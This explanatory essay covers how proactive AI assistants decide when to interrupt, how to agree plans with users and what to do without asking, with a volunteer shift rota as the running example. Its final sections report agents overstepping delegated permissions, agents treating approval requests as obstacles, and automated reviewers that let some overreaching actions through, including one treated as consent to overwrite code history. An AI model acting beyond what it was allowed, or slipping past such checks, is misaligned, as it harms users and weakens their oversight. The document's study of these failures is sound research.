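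An alert is also less likely to be wanted when the need it detects is rare. The imaginary detector in the previous section sent about 13 alerts a day, of which 3 were useful, so each alert had a 23% chance of being wanted. If each useful alert saves the user 10 minutes, she gains 17 minutes a day when every alert takes 1 minute to answer, but loses 35 minutes a day when every alert takes 5.

*Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a model far smaller than a large language model (LLM) to estimate when a user needs help. The system represents computer activity as a network, linking each event, such as editing a file, to the files, applications and web pages it involved and to the events before and after it. The small model passes information along these links, then scores whether the current event calls for help and which of the linked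 items matter. A language model receives the recent history with up to 20 of those items and writes a suggestion only if the first score reaches 0.5.

This lets an assistant watch constantly with little computation. The small model takes 11 milliseconds per event on a server and 14 on a consumer laptop, where it uses about 220 megabytes of memory. An earlier desktop demonstration called a language model every 15 seconds, mostly to decide whether to speak. The small model was also the best of nine designs at ranking moments that needed help above those that didn't.

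Liu and colleagues then attached the small model to 14 language models. The language models' F1 scores, which combine the share of suggestions that are right with the share of needs caught, rose by 16.7 points on average. Qwen3-8B, for instance, had made a suggestion at almost every opportunity, and only 15% of its suggestions were right. With the small model in front of it, 57% were right, and it still caught 97% of the needs.

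Choosing when to call the language model accounted for a small part of that gain. When Liu and colleagues called it at every event and kept everything else the same, the average score fell by only 3.2 points. The selected context and the new prompt probably produced most of the gain. Most events in the training data warranted help, so knowing when to stay silent mattered less there than it would in an ordinary inbox.

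The cut-off of 0.5 also needs care. If the score were a true probability, 0.5 would suit a user who loses 5 minutes to each suggestion and saves 10 when it is useful, but it would be too strict for someone who can dismiss a suggestion in seconds. A score of 0.5 may not mean a 50% chance, however, because training gave less weight to the events that called for help, which were very common. The training labels record whether a moment came with a suggested task or an accepted one, but not how disruptive the interruption was. A small model can identify promising moments, but a designer or user still has to specify how disruptive an interruption would be.

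### Other people and repeated interruptions

Horvitz's utilities count only the user's gains and losses. That was reasonable for Lookout, which filled in appointments on the user's own calendar for her to review, but moving shifts affects other people. If a wrong change also makes each of the twelve helpers spend 5 minutes reading and replying, the loss rises from 40 minutes to 100, and the threshold for acting rises from 97.5% to 99%.

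A designer can add those minutes to the calculation, but an assistant that learns from the organiser's reactions won't discover them. The minutes also don't measure how a helper feels about losing a shift she had asked for. This is one reason to require the assistant to ask for approval before risky actions, however confident it is.

The rule also treats each decision as if it were the only one that day. Suppose the assistant has ten questions, each with a 30% chance of leading to wanted help. If each question takes 1 minute of the user's time, asking all ten appears to save her 20 minutes. But suppose each interruption uses up half a minute more than the one before, because she is more tired and further behind. The fifth question then only breaks even, and asking all ten loses her 2.5 minutes overall. An assistant that considers each question separately, and assumes each takes 1 minute,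 will still ask them all.

Some evidence suggests that such burdens carry over. Lepine and colleagues studied transcripts of finance professionals working with GPT-4o and found that once either side's messages became scattered and hard to follow, they tended to stay that way, and the conversations rarely became clearer on their own. Confusion in a prompt also spread slightly to the model's next reply, but any spread from the model's reply to the next prompt was too weak to detect.

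An assistant that weighs each question separately can also undervalue it. If the organiser replies that she always closes the cash desk when they are short of people, her answer settles later cases as well. The first question may be worth asking even if it causes her more trouble than it saves that day.

### How current agents choose

Oh and colleagues used Proactivity-Gym to test whether agents make these choices well. Its 10 simulated scenarios contain 124 tasks in areas such as travel, shopping and research. Each scenario comes with three versions of the user. The *Reviewer* wants to approve every change, the *Planner* lets the agent save plans, and the *Operator* also lets it take specified actions, such as making a £160 purchase.

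The study tested nine models with three harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and memory. Not every model ran on every harness, so there were 23 combinations, each run 90 times.

In every scenario, two jobs compete at some point. In one, a user buying a computer monitor has 20 minutes on the phone. Reviewing the purchase takes 10 minutes and discussing an extended warranty takes 20. Orders close at noon, but the user can add the warranty within the next 30 days. The agent should bring up the purchase now and explicitly put off the warranty until a later session.

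Across all combinations of model and harness, agents attended to the urgent job immediately in 44.3% of runs, but explicitly postponed the other job in only 10.8%. Claude Opus 5 did both in 62.2% of runs with the OpenClaw harness and 41.1% with Claude Code. No other combination did both in more than 25.6% of runs.

In some of these failures, the agent doesn't mention the second job. An agent that handles the purchase but never brings up the warranty gets no credit, even though it was right to put the purchase first. This scoring is fair for an assistant meant to remember things for the user, since she would have to remember the warranty herself.

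Agents also misjudged how far to go, choosing the intervention depth the user wanted in 36% to 54% of tasks, depending on the combination. When users had delegated an action, agents made no valid attempt at it in 77% of cases, and even Claude Opus 5 made none in 46%. Some of the weaker models may have been unable to do the job. But the ability to do a task appears to be fairly separate from the ability to judge whether to ask first. Giving GPT 5.6 Sol more time to reason raised its score for work quality from 50.0 to 58.9, while its agreement with users about depth barely changed (51.2% to 53.9%).

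These are rough measurements. The users are simulated, the main tests ran with reasoning switched off, and the figures for competing jobs come from ten situations. Two AI models judged whether an agent had set the right priorities, and one gave full credit in 12.5% of runs while the other did so in 7.9%. They agreed on most verdicts largely because most runs failed.

### What unrequested help costs

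The 1 minute and 5 minutes in the worked example represent how much an interruption disrupts someone, which researchers have tried to observe directly. Pu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Assistance or Disruption?*, had 18 programmers use three versions of a coding assistant. One responded only when asked. Another sent messages and edited code on its own initiative. A third did the same, but also showed where it was working with a moving cursor and let the programmer attach a conversation to particular lines of code.

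Programmers understood the assistant's responses faster when it took the initiative than when they had to prompt it. These programmers had the advantage of already looking at the relevant code. An organiser who gets a message about the cash desk while writing a grant application doesn't have that advantage.

The assistant without a cursor also disrupted people's work, and they lost track of what it was doing. The version with the cursor and the attached conversations reduced both problems. Some participants were uneasy because they understood their own code less well.

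Pu and colleagues studied 18 people doing set programming tasks, a design better suited to revealing problems than measuring them. Both proactive versions were designed to step in between pieces of work. The study had no version that interrupted at bad moments, so it couldn't measure how much the timing helped. Pu and colleagues also added the cursor and the attached conversations at the same time, so either might explain the improvement.

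Lepine and colleagues linked extraneous load to poorer work, but they also found that the finance professionals produced better valuations when they used more of the model's content. The regression coefficient was about 0.33 for content use and about −0.48 for extraneous load. The benefit of using the content did not change with load, so useful answers still helped in a muddled conversation but did not reduce the harm from the muddle.

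As extraneous load rose, experienced professionals took more of the model's content into their reports. Extra suggestions hurt less experienced people most, and they gained more from each piece of content, but they didn't turn to it as much to compensate for the added load.

That evidence applies only loosely to a proactive assistant. It is correlational, based on transcripts, and comes from GPT-4o, an old model. The unrequested material was also just extra information in a chat the user had opened for that task. A model that brings up tax rates in a conversation about growth forecasts changes the subject but doesn't interrupt the user's other work, whereas a background agent can do both.

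Besides taking time, help can also make people feel threatened. Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, asked 761 full-time workers in the United States to imagine preparing a presentation for a client. Some read that they had asked for help, and others that they had received it without asking. The helper was either ChatGPT or a colleague. Participants then rated how threatened they felt, for example whether the helper made them question their own competence.

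People found unrequested help from ChatGPT more threatening than help they had requested (2.70 compared with 2.37), and they were less willing to accept it (4.91 compared with 5.43). Unrequested help raised threat more when it came from a colleague, from 1.83 to 2.83, so the effect isn't limited to AI.

In a second study, 571 people imagined an AI add-on for PowerPoint. They rated help they had requested at 2.47 for threat. The rating was 2.93 when the add-on offered help and waited for an answer, and 2.84 when it delivered a draft without asking. The difference between those last two ratings is too small to be reliable. Asking first evidently doesn't stop unrequested help from feeling threatening, so the decision rule should count that feeling as well as the time it takes to answer a question.

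This doesn't mean that acting is no worse than asking. The add-on that "acted" only attached a draft, which the user could ignore. In Oh and colleagues' terms, that is still a suggestion, and it is very different from writing to twelve helpers.

The effects were also small. Whether the help had been requested explained less than 1% of the variation in how threatening people found ChatGPT. Vignettes measure what people say they would feel and do on one imagined occasion, and people might feel differently after a month of good suggestions. Harari and Amir suggest that people may mind unrequested help less in areas that matter little to their self-image, such as cooking. An organiser who is proud of her rota may resent help with it more than one who took on the job reluctantly.

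A study of 30 people by Oh and colleagues shows the downside of acting without permission more clearly. The participants, students and professionals who already knew language models well, read logs of simulated weeks in which an agent always did its work correctly but sometimes ignored whether the user wanted it to ask first.

On a five-point scale, trust fell by an average of 1.86 points when an agent stopped respecting the user's preference, but rose by only 1.27 points when an agent started respecting it. In the log with a single midweek lapse, trust began at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, although participants rated the agent's final choice as highly appropriate.

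The participants also chose between complete work that ignored the user's preference and slightly incomplete work that respected it. They chose the incomplete work 68.3% of the time when the user wanted the agent to ask first, but only 15.0% of the time when the user had delegated the task. People seem to forgive an unnecessary question more readily than an unauthorised act, at least when they are reading about another user. But one participant stopped trusting an agent that twice asked for approval after the user had told it not to.

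With a lapse of this kind, a wrong action takes up more of the organiser's time than the repair alone. If she trusts the assistant less afterwards, she will check its later work more closely or refuse help she would have accepted. That extra time should also be counted in the 40 minutes.

### Timing, batching and deferring

Horvitz measured how long several Lookout users looked at an email before they called up the scheduling service. They took longer with longer messages, up to a limit, and Lookout used this pattern to delay its offers until users had probably finished reading. A similar delay might reduce the premature proposals that Nathani and colleagues observed, where the assistant suggested a response to an email that the user hadn't opened yet.

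Lepine and colleagues reviewed earlier research and concluded that help works better at natural transitions, such as the end of a subtask, than after a period of inactivity. A person who has stopped typing may be stuck, but may also be reading, planning or waiting for a colleague.

Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*, got a more favourable result for inactivity as a cue for the AI to step in. They gave 66 people sliding-block puzzles and a budget of $3 per puzzle, which shrank by 1 cent a second and by 5 cents for each move the AI made. In one condition, people pressed a button for help. In the other, they decided beforehand how long they had to be idle before the AI stepped in, and how many moves it would make. They performed about equally well either way, but viewed the AI more favourably when it used the timer, even if they finished with little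 money left.

The two findings are compatible, because users in the puzzle study decided what a pause should mean. They also had only one task, received help that was always correct, and could press a button to stop it. An assistant working for an organiser can't assume that she is stuck on the rota because she has been idle for ten seconds. But it could let her choose when to hear about problems, for instance after lunch or when she closes a document.

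People strongly prefer to wait when immediate help would interfere with their current task. In one situation Oh and colleagues gave participants, an AI allowance was too small to cover both an urgent job application and extra work for the next one. Across such situations, 26.7% of responses accepted correct help that competed with the current task. When the agent instead did the work overnight and left a flawed draft, 97.8% were willing to use it. On average, participants said they would spend about 20 minutes correcting it.

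The two percentages overstate the effect of timing. The immediate help put something urgent at risk, and the question about the flawed draft compared that draft with making the material from scratch. In a fairer test, immediate help took only ten minutes of review and threatened no deadline. Participants still chose overnight work in 64.4% of responses. One person who preferred immediate help explained that people can't correct an agent while they're asleep.

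The basic decision rule doesn't include waiting as an option. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) treats monitoring and deferring as separate options, alongside acting, asking and deliberately holding back. In one example, an assistant picks up a critical warning from a system at work, a burst of family messages about a school event, and an alert that its user hasn't moved for hours. The warning should come first, the health alert can wait for a pause, and a summary of the messages can come later. If the messages reported that a child was on the way to hospital, they would take priority. Ferreira, who works for an AI company, offers a theory without experiments, but the example shows why an assistant needs to compare possible notifications before sending any.

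Horvitz's arithmetic extends easily to deferral. Suppose a question costs 5 minutes now and 1 minute at lunchtime. Waiting saves 4 minutes on the question but makes the help less valuable if the organiser wanted it. Waiting is therefore better as long as

*p × (minutes lost through delay) < 4*

If there is a 60% chance that she wants help, the delay is acceptable as long as it loses her no more than 6.7 minutes. Holding the rota question until lunch does almost no harm on Wednesday morning, but at 11:45 on Saturday the same delay would leave the cash desk empty.

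Batching should help for a similar reason. Suppose each question takes 5 minutes of the user's time, 4 of which go on switching away from other work and back. Ten questions asked separately then take 50 minutes, but ten asked together take 14, or 1.4 each. At 1.4 minutes each, the assistant can reasonably ask about anything between 14% and 96.5% likely, so it can raise more of its doubts and does less on its own. This is only a calculation, though, and none of these experiments compared a batch of questions with the same questions asked one at a time. A user faced with ten questions may not read the last few carefully, and a batch has to leave out anything that can't wait.

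An assistant that defers a question also has to come back to it. Oh and colleagues scored agents' plans for returning to a deferred job from 0 (no workable plan) to 100 (a concrete and feasible plan). Claude Opus 5 averaged 50.7, and no other model averaged more than 15.7. If an assistant puts off the rota question on Wednesday and never returns to it, the organiser has fewer days to find someone for the cash desk, just as she would if the assistant had stayed silent.

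## Turning a vague goal into an agreed plan

Suppose the assistant asks about Wednesday's lunchtime gap on the cash desk, and the organiser replies, "Yes, sort out the shifts." She has told it that she wants help, but not what a good rota would look like. Turning her reply into a plan involves decisions she may care about.

### What the instruction leaves open

To plan, the assistant has to break the goal into parts, find the constraints, choose between the options and put the steps in order. For the rota, the parts are covering the cash desk from noon to two, filling any gap this creates elsewhere, and telling the people affected. Some constraints, such as who is free, are in the organiser's records, but there are others she knows and has not written down, such as which two helpers have fallen out.

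The assistant might still have several options. It could ask the other experienced helper to come at noon instead of two, move a newcomer to the cash desk after a quick lesson, or split the two hours between two long-standing volunteers who are used to choosing their own shifts. All of these fill the gap, so a program that checks only whether every slot is filled would rate them equally. But the first relies again on someone who may already do more than her share, the second risks mistakes with the money, and the third may offend people who think ten years of service has earned them that choice.

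The order of the steps matters too. Writing to all eleven other helpers at once is quick, but if two accept, the organiser has to turn one down. Asking them one by one avoids that, but puts the most pressure on whoever is asked first.

An organiser who works out the rota herself answers these questions as she goes, often without noticing. Once she delegates the planning, the answers have to come from her instructions, the assistant's memory or the model's guesses.

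### Four ways to arrive at a plan

Letting the assistant plan alone takes the least effort from the user and works well when she can easily throw away a bad result, such as a draft rota that nobody else has seen. It works badly when the plan includes writing to helpers, because she may not learn what the assistant decided until she reads their replies.

The assistant can also ask clarifying questions first. "Should I go to the most experienced people, or share the changes out?" takes seconds to answer and may rule out half the options. But these questions can't cover assumptions the assistant hasn't identified.

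Showing the user a plan can reveal those assumptions. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to buy a charger for a Surface laptop. The goal is clear, so the agent has no reason to ask about it and plans to search Amazon. A user who knows that only Microsoft's site officially sells the charger can correct that step before the agent starts.

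Magentic-UI, a research prototype from Microsoft, asks the user questions if a request is unclear, then writes a plan as a list of steps in ordinary language. The user can edit the plan directly or change it by sending a message, and Magentic-UI starts work only when the user accepts it. A plan written as computer code could express more complicated procedures, but most people would find it harder to read. Mozannar and colleagues hypothesize that the effort of agreeing on a plan first is worthwhile because a misunderstanding is easier to correct before an agent has worked for an hour than afterwards.

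In joint planning, the user and the assistant both contribute steps and divide the work. An organiser might ring the long-standing volunteers herself and leave the assistant to check who is free.

*Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) tested a mixture of these designs on spreadsheets. The agent asked questions that users could skip. If they skipped one, it made an assumption and stated it in the plan instead of asking again. Plans had at most seven steps of one sentence each, and users could edit them or run only the first few steps. The 24 participants used both this version and one that started work immediately.

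With the planning version, people made fewer corrections later and liked the tool more, but their finished spreadsheets were not notably different. Planning mostly led people to explain sooner what they wanted. They spent more effort on instructions and less on repairs, and it isn't clear that the total fell. The study had only 24 participants, too few to reveal a modest difference in quality. The researchers work at Microsoft, which has since added the feature to Excel.

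Early explanation is probably more useful for the rota than for a household budget, because a user can't unsend a message asking someone to give up their Saturday lunch, while she can revise a budget at any time.

### What happens when people edit the plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether users improve an assistant's plans. It gave 248 people six everyday tasks and an assistant based on GPT-3.5-turbo, which wrote a plan for each task and then carried it out in a simulation. Half of the participants could edit the plan, and the rest had to accept it. Within each half, some could also correct the assistant's actions as it worked, which made four groups of about 60. Three of the original plans were flawed and three were correct.

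The table covers the two groups that couldn't correct the assistant's actions, so they differ only in whether they could edit the plan. The researchers rated plan quality from 1 to 5.

| Task | Original plan | Plan quality without and with editing | Correct results without and with editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 2.0 → 2.3 | 0% → 10% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 3.0 → 2.9 | 78% → 66% |
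| Book a television repair | Flawed | 3.0 → 2.7 | 44% → 36% |
| Set an alarm | Correct | 5.0 → 4.3 | 95% → 75% |
| Book flights | Correct | 5.0 → 4.6 | 98% → 92% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 5.0 → 4.7 | 6% → 3% |

When He and colleagues combined the groups, they found that editing reliably improved one plan, for exchanging currency, and made four worse, including all three that had been correct. Editing reliably changed the final results for only two tasks, improving the currency exchange and worsening the alarm.

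The currency plan was flawed because one step contained both a purchase and a sale. The assistant could perform only one action per step, so it left one out. Participants had learned this rule in a tutorial and had a button for splitting steps, but few fixed the plan.

Part of the harm to good plans comes from the scale, since a plan with the top score can't score any higher. But 104 of the 121 people who could edit changed at least one plan, and they deleted steps 394 times but added them only 183 times. Some complained that the plans were too detailed. They may have removed lines that looked redundant but contained a date or an account number the assistant needed, although He and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

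Editing was also hard work. It increased people's mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and left them less confident in the plans.

These results come from an old model, and a current one could probably handle a step that contained two transactions. The tasks also weren't the participants' own, so they had no private knowledge to improve a plan for, say, a currency order. An organiser who knows her helpers can use that knowledge to improve a rota, but she will face the same difficulty as the participants if she has to guess which details the assistant needs.

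### Why a plausible plan is hard to reject

He and colleagues also asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. Between 80% and 89% of those who couldn't edit the currency plan trusted it, although it failed every time. Overall, people's trust matched the quality of the plan only about half the time, and being able to edit didn't change that average.

That measure is rather harsh because it counts trust in a plan with any defect as a mistake, even though the flawed credit card plan still worked in 78% of fully automatic runs. The currency plan is better evidence of misplaced trust.

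He and colleagues suggest that people believed the plans because they were clearly organised and covered most of the request. One participant found planning difficult and mostly kept the original plans because "they looked fine".

A reader can check what a plan contains more easily than what it leaves out. For example, the assistant might propose asking the other experienced helper to come at noon, then updating the rota and telling everyone. Nothing in this plan is false, but to see that it is a poor one, the organiser has to remember that this helper filled two gaps last month and looks after her grandchildren on Saturday mornings. The organiser also has to think of the honesty box, which the plan doesn't mention.

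She would have had to remember the same things to make the plan herself. Suppose planning would take her 20 minutes, with 12 spent recalling what she knows about the helpers, 5 comparing options and 3 writing down the steps. If she reviews the plan carefully, she still spends 17 minutes recalling and comparing, and reading it might take the 3 minutes she saved on writing. She could skim the plan in 2 minutes and save 18, but then she would know only that it seems sensible, not whether it would work in practice.

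Reviewing a plan takes much less effort when its constraints are explicit. Anyone can see that a helper is assigned to two places at once, and software can check for this without the organiser. The assistant would save her more time if it ran these checks itself and pointed her to the few steps that depend on something only she knows.

One way to reach an agreed plan is to ask about the assumptions behind it. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people writing tasks for which an AI system produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group had to identify assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider how the outcome would change if a key step were different, a third did both exercises, and a fourth did neither.

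Identifying assumptions reduced over-reliance the most and didn't increase mental load. Doing both exercises had no clear advantage. But participants thought the what-if exercise was more helpful, so a company that chose between the two by asking its users would pick the one that reduced over-reliance less.

It may matter that people had to look for the assumptions themselves. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants who used it to check the agent's finished work found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. Reading a list may be too passive to change anyone's mind. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two experiments used different tasks, and one concerned plans while the other concerned completed work.

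### Planning in stages

A user can let work start before approving the whole plan. Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024) built *Cocoa*, a document editor in which an agent proposes a plan for a research question. The user can rewrite the steps, assign each to herself or the agent, run them one at a time, and change the remaining steps after seeing the results.

Sixteen researchers tried Cocoa and an ordinary chat window, both running the same agent, on unfinished tasks from their own projects. They rated Cocoa easier to steer, with a median of 4 out of 5 compared with 3 for the chat, but rated the two about equally for ease of use and usefulness. They spent 34% of the session just inspecting output with Cocoa, compared with 54% with the chat, and 15% correcting or adding to the agent's work, compared with 3%.

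Participants edited 28 of the 86 steps, about a third, and reassigned 15. Most gave every step to the agent, some because they were curious about what it could do and others because the session was short. When seven of them used Cocoa on their own projects for a week, they kept more steps for themselves, especially close reading and decisions about the direction of the research. A short trial may therefore exaggerate how much planning people want to hand over.

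The study was small, and all the participants were researchers in or near computer science. Feng and colleagues also compared Cocoa with a chat window, not with a system that shows an editable plan at the start, so they can't say how much of the benefit came from working in stages.

Planning the rota in stages would work well because the organiser's choices depend on what the assistant finds. If it first checks who is free, it may discover that only newcomers are available. The organiser then doesn't have to decide whether experience matters more than sharing out the work, only whether to let a newcomer handle the money or close the desk. She avoids questions about options that don't exist, but each stage interrupts her again.

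Planning together also requires an assistant that can change course. Abbas and colleagues had 12 graduate students talk to a coaching agent every morning and evening for two weeks. Each morning, it asked what they planned to do. Students accepted some of its suggestions, bargained over others and corrected its assumptions about their day. Conversations broke down when the agent stuck to its own course or took its turn too early. An assistant that keeps asking about the cash desk after the organiser has brought up the car park would have the same problem.

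### Remembered preferences

An assistant that remembers earlier answers can ask fewer questions. If the organiser has said that she wants experienced people on the cash desk and never asks the same helper to change shifts twice, the assistant can rule out several plans without consulting her. Magentic-UI can also save a plan from a finished task and reuse it for similar requests.

*Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes preferences that users state from those that an agent infers from behaviour. Stated preferences are informative but rare, so agents often rely on inference. The survey also separates communication and reasoning habits, which are often stable across tasks, from preferences about particular subjects, which vary more with the situation. The organiser will probably still prefer short messages next time, but she may choose a different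 helper for the cash desk.

Preferences inferred from approvals are particularly doubtful. Suppose the organiser has accepted three plans in which the same helper fills a gap. The assistant may conclude that she likes to rely on this person, when she was only accepting plans that looked fine. It will then propose the same helper more often, and each approval will seem to confirm the preference.

Even a preference the user stated clearly can go out of date. Perhaps the organiser wanted experienced people on the cash desk because newcomers gave the wrong change. This year the sale takes only cards, so anyone could do the job. An assistant that stored the rule without the reason will keep ruling out nine or ten suitable people, and it won't check with the organiser, because it stored the preference to avoid asking.

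The assistant could store each preference with its reason and date, and show the preferences that shaped the plan, for example "I considered only people who have handled cash, as you asked last spring." That sentence takes a few seconds to read and gives the organiser a chance to mention the card reader. But if every plan comes with fifteen such sentences, she will stop reading them. So the assistant should show only the preferences that ruled out the most options or that depend on something likely to have changed.

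### Delegating the means and delegating the end

Someone who delegates the means decides what counts as success and lets the assistant work out how to achieve it. The organiser does this if she says, "Keep someone experienced on the cash desk until two, and don't ask anyone who has already swapped this month." Someone who delegates the end also lets the assistant decide what counts as success. "Sort out the shifts" comes close to that, because the assistant has to weigh fairness against experience.

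Arguably, a user keeps her authority only if she delegates the means and sets the standard for success herself. An organiser who has set the standard for a rota can object when the assistant falls short of it. If the assistant has set the standard, almost any rota can pass as a success, and she can dislike the result but can't say that the assistant failed to do what she asked. The choice of standard also determines who gives up their lunch, and the helpers will reasonably hold her responsible for that choice.

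A clear goal also limits what the assistant should do. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) defines a "boundary violation" as an agent doing more than the user understood she had delegated. But a user who delegates a vague goal may have no definite boundary in mind.

The main objection is that people often work out what they want while deciding how to get it. The organiser may sincerely say that she wants the fairest rota, then see that it puts a nervous newcomer in charge of the money and realise that she cares about fairness less than she thought. Similarly, several participants in the Cocoa study became clearer about what they wanted to explore only after the agent had carried out the early steps. Requiring users to fix their goals before delegating anything would mean asking for answers they don't have yet.

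How a goal is reached can also matter in itself. Asking the newest helper last is one way to fill a shift, but it also shows her where she stands in the group. No rule set in advance will classify every such choice correctly.

Given this objection, the user shouldn't have to specify her goals at the start, but she can still keep the authority to decide them. When the assistant finds that the plans differ in something she might value, it can ask her to choose. It might offer two rotas and explain that one shares out the work while the other keeps experienced people on the cash desk. She can then work out what she wants by comparing real options, and the assistant can handle the remaining steps.

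The user may also tell the assistant to choose for her. Letting someone else decide is a normal use of authority if the person knows what she is giving away. The claim that people keep their authority only if they delegate nothing beyond the means is therefore too strong. The user loses authority when the assistant makes a choice she would have wanted to make and she doesn't realise there was a choice.

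The assistant therefore has to recognise which choices the organiser would want to make herself. It doesn't need to ask whether to send the messages by email or text, unless one of the helpers never reads email. Current models are poor at this judgment, as their unhelpful questions in *π-Bench* suggest. Until they improve, the organiser can add one sentence to her instruction about what she would least like to happen. "Sort out the shifts, but don't upset the regulars" is still vague, but the assistant can tell from it which choice to bring back to her.

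## Setting what the assistant may do without asking

Suppose the organiser has settled on a plan in which the assistant asks the other experienced helper to come at noon instead of two, updates the shared rota if the helper agrees, and tells everyone about the change. The organiser still has to decide which of these steps the assistant may take without asking her. She will spend the evening approving things if it asks about every step, but if it never asks, she will learn of its mistakes from the helpers.

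### From reading to acting

Permissions cover what an assistant may read, what it may change, what it must ask about, and what only the user may do.

The Indian Express points out that agents such as dots work best with broad access to a user's data, apps and accounts, which gives people a reason to grant it. They may also grant more than they realise, because dots share app permissions with ChatGPT and with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*. A mailbox the organiser connected to ChatGPT last year may therefore already be open to her dot. Disconnecting it stops further reading but doesn't erase what the dot has stored. When dots launched, users couldn't view or edit individual memories and could only reset the dot, which also deleted its conversations and scheduled tasks.

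Permission to change things can be broad or narrow. An assistant told "you may edit my files" can change the book-sale rota, but also the accounts and the organiser's will. Limiting the permission to the rota spreadsheet takes a little longer to set up and rules out most of the serious mistakes.

When the assistant has to ask, the user can often approve either that one action or that type of action. OpenAI's *running codex safely* describes both options for Codex. Approving the type creates a standing permission, which the user grants with one click in the middle of a task, when she is thinking about the action in front of her and not about all the later ones the permission will cover.

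Some actions are so serious that the assistant should not even ask to take them. Changing an email password is one example, since a mistake could lock the organiser out of the account she would need to fix the problem.

### Sorting actions by what a mistake would do

The right permission for an action depends mainly on whether the user can undo it, how serious a mistake would be and whom it would affect.

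An undo button can make an action look more reversible than it is, because an edit is easy to reverse only until someone relies on it. The organiser can restore yesterday's rota in seconds, but if a helper has already read the new one and promised to have lunch with her sister on Saturday, she will still have plans that day.

A spending limit can reduce the cost of a mistake, but a limit of £20 per purchase still allows ten purchases of £20. Setting a limit also doesn't mean the user wants to buy anything, so Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* suggests telling a dot outright that a budget is not authorisation to spend.

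Users most easily overlook effects on other people, because they don't bear those effects themselves. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who lets the company's coding agent, Claude Code, write all his code without asking for approval. He makes an exception for work that involves other teams. When the agent reviews a colleague's code for him, he reads the review before it goes out.

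The table applies these tests to the rota.

| Action | Can the organiser undo it? | Cost of a mistake | Others affected | Suitable permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the rota and her email | No, the assistant may keep what it learned | Loss of privacy | Everyone who wrote to her | Standing, for accounts she has chosen |
| Draft a new rota in a private copy | Yes | Seconds | Nobody | Standing |
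| Ask the experienced helper to come at noon | No | An apology, or a lost volunteer | One helper | Approval of the exact message |
| Remind someone who hasn't replied | No | Mild annoyance | One helper | Standing, for one reminder |
| Change the shared rota | Until people rely on it | An empty cash desk | All twelve | Standing, once those who are moving have agreed |
| Announce the change | No | Twelve confused people | All twelve | Approval of one message |
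| Buy a second cash box | Usually, by returning it | The price | The shop | Approval |
| Change the email password | Perhaps not | Loss of the account | Anyone who shares it | Organiser only |

Three of the four standing permissions have limits, which makes them safer than unconditional ones. For example, the assistant may change the shared rota only after the people whose places would change have agreed.

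Sorting actions one at a time can miss harm that comes from combining them. Reading the helpers' phone numbers is harmless, and so is writing to all twelve helpers, but a group message that includes everyone's number may upset someone who gave hers only to the organiser. The assistant therefore has to check what a message contains as well as whether it may send one.

### How dots divide the work

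A dot without an assignment can do what OpenAI calls proactive research, which means reading the sources the user has connected and saving private notes. According to the help pages that Search Engine Journal quotes, its research tools can't directly send messages, change content through connected apps or control a browser or computer. A dot could find the rota clash overnight and note who is free at noon, but it couldn't message anyone as part of that research.

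Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* reports that, for everything else, dots start with built-in rules about when to act and when to ask. Users can add Custom Rules that make these stricter or looser, but no Custom Rule can lift the limits on background research. Tom's Guide recommends a rule that lets the dot draft emails but requires the user to approve the exact wording and recipients before it sends one. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила dots* (2026) reports that critical actions, such as changing account passwords, always need the user's direct participation.

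Background research is safe to the extent that the dot has no tool for sending anything, but the dot has to interpret a Custom Rule written in ordinary words. For example, if the organiser allows reminders without approval and a helper has already ignored one message about her shift, the dot has to decide whether "Could you come at noon instead?" is a reminder.

OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also lists a separate check before dots act. OpenAI has described a similar check in more detail for Codex. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain that an agent built to finish a task is under pressure to treat an approval request as one more obstacle. They therefore use a second agent whose only job is to decide whether an action should go ahead, based on what the user wanted, the security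 policy and the likely effects.

In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 went beyond what Codex could do by default and would have needed a person's approval if a second agent hadn't reviewed them. The reviewer allowed 713 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so the user answered 3 questions instead of 720. In artificial test cases where an agent overstepped while trying to help, the reviewer refused 90.3% of the actions. The check in dots may work differently, and people have feelings about a rota that a security policy doesn't cover.

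OpenAI says that since the launch it has made dots less likely to ask again for permission the user has already given. They still check before important actions, and the user approves every purchase. According to Tom's Guide, purchases through ChatGPT's own wallet also need biometric verification, such as a fingerprint. With the user's approval, a dot can also pay with a card saved on a shop's website, so Tom's Guide advises setting the same spending rule for every payment method.

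Asking fewer repeated questions will help only if the dot can tell what the user has already allowed. Suppose the organiser approves a message asking one helper to come at noon, and the helper declines. She may think she has also approved sending the same message to the next person on the list if she cares only about filling the gap, but not if that person is a regular who dislikes being second choice.

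Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a test of the company's own automatic check on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than employees wanted. The check let 17% of them through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission for the action. In one, a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the check counted this as consent to overwrite the record of earlier versions.

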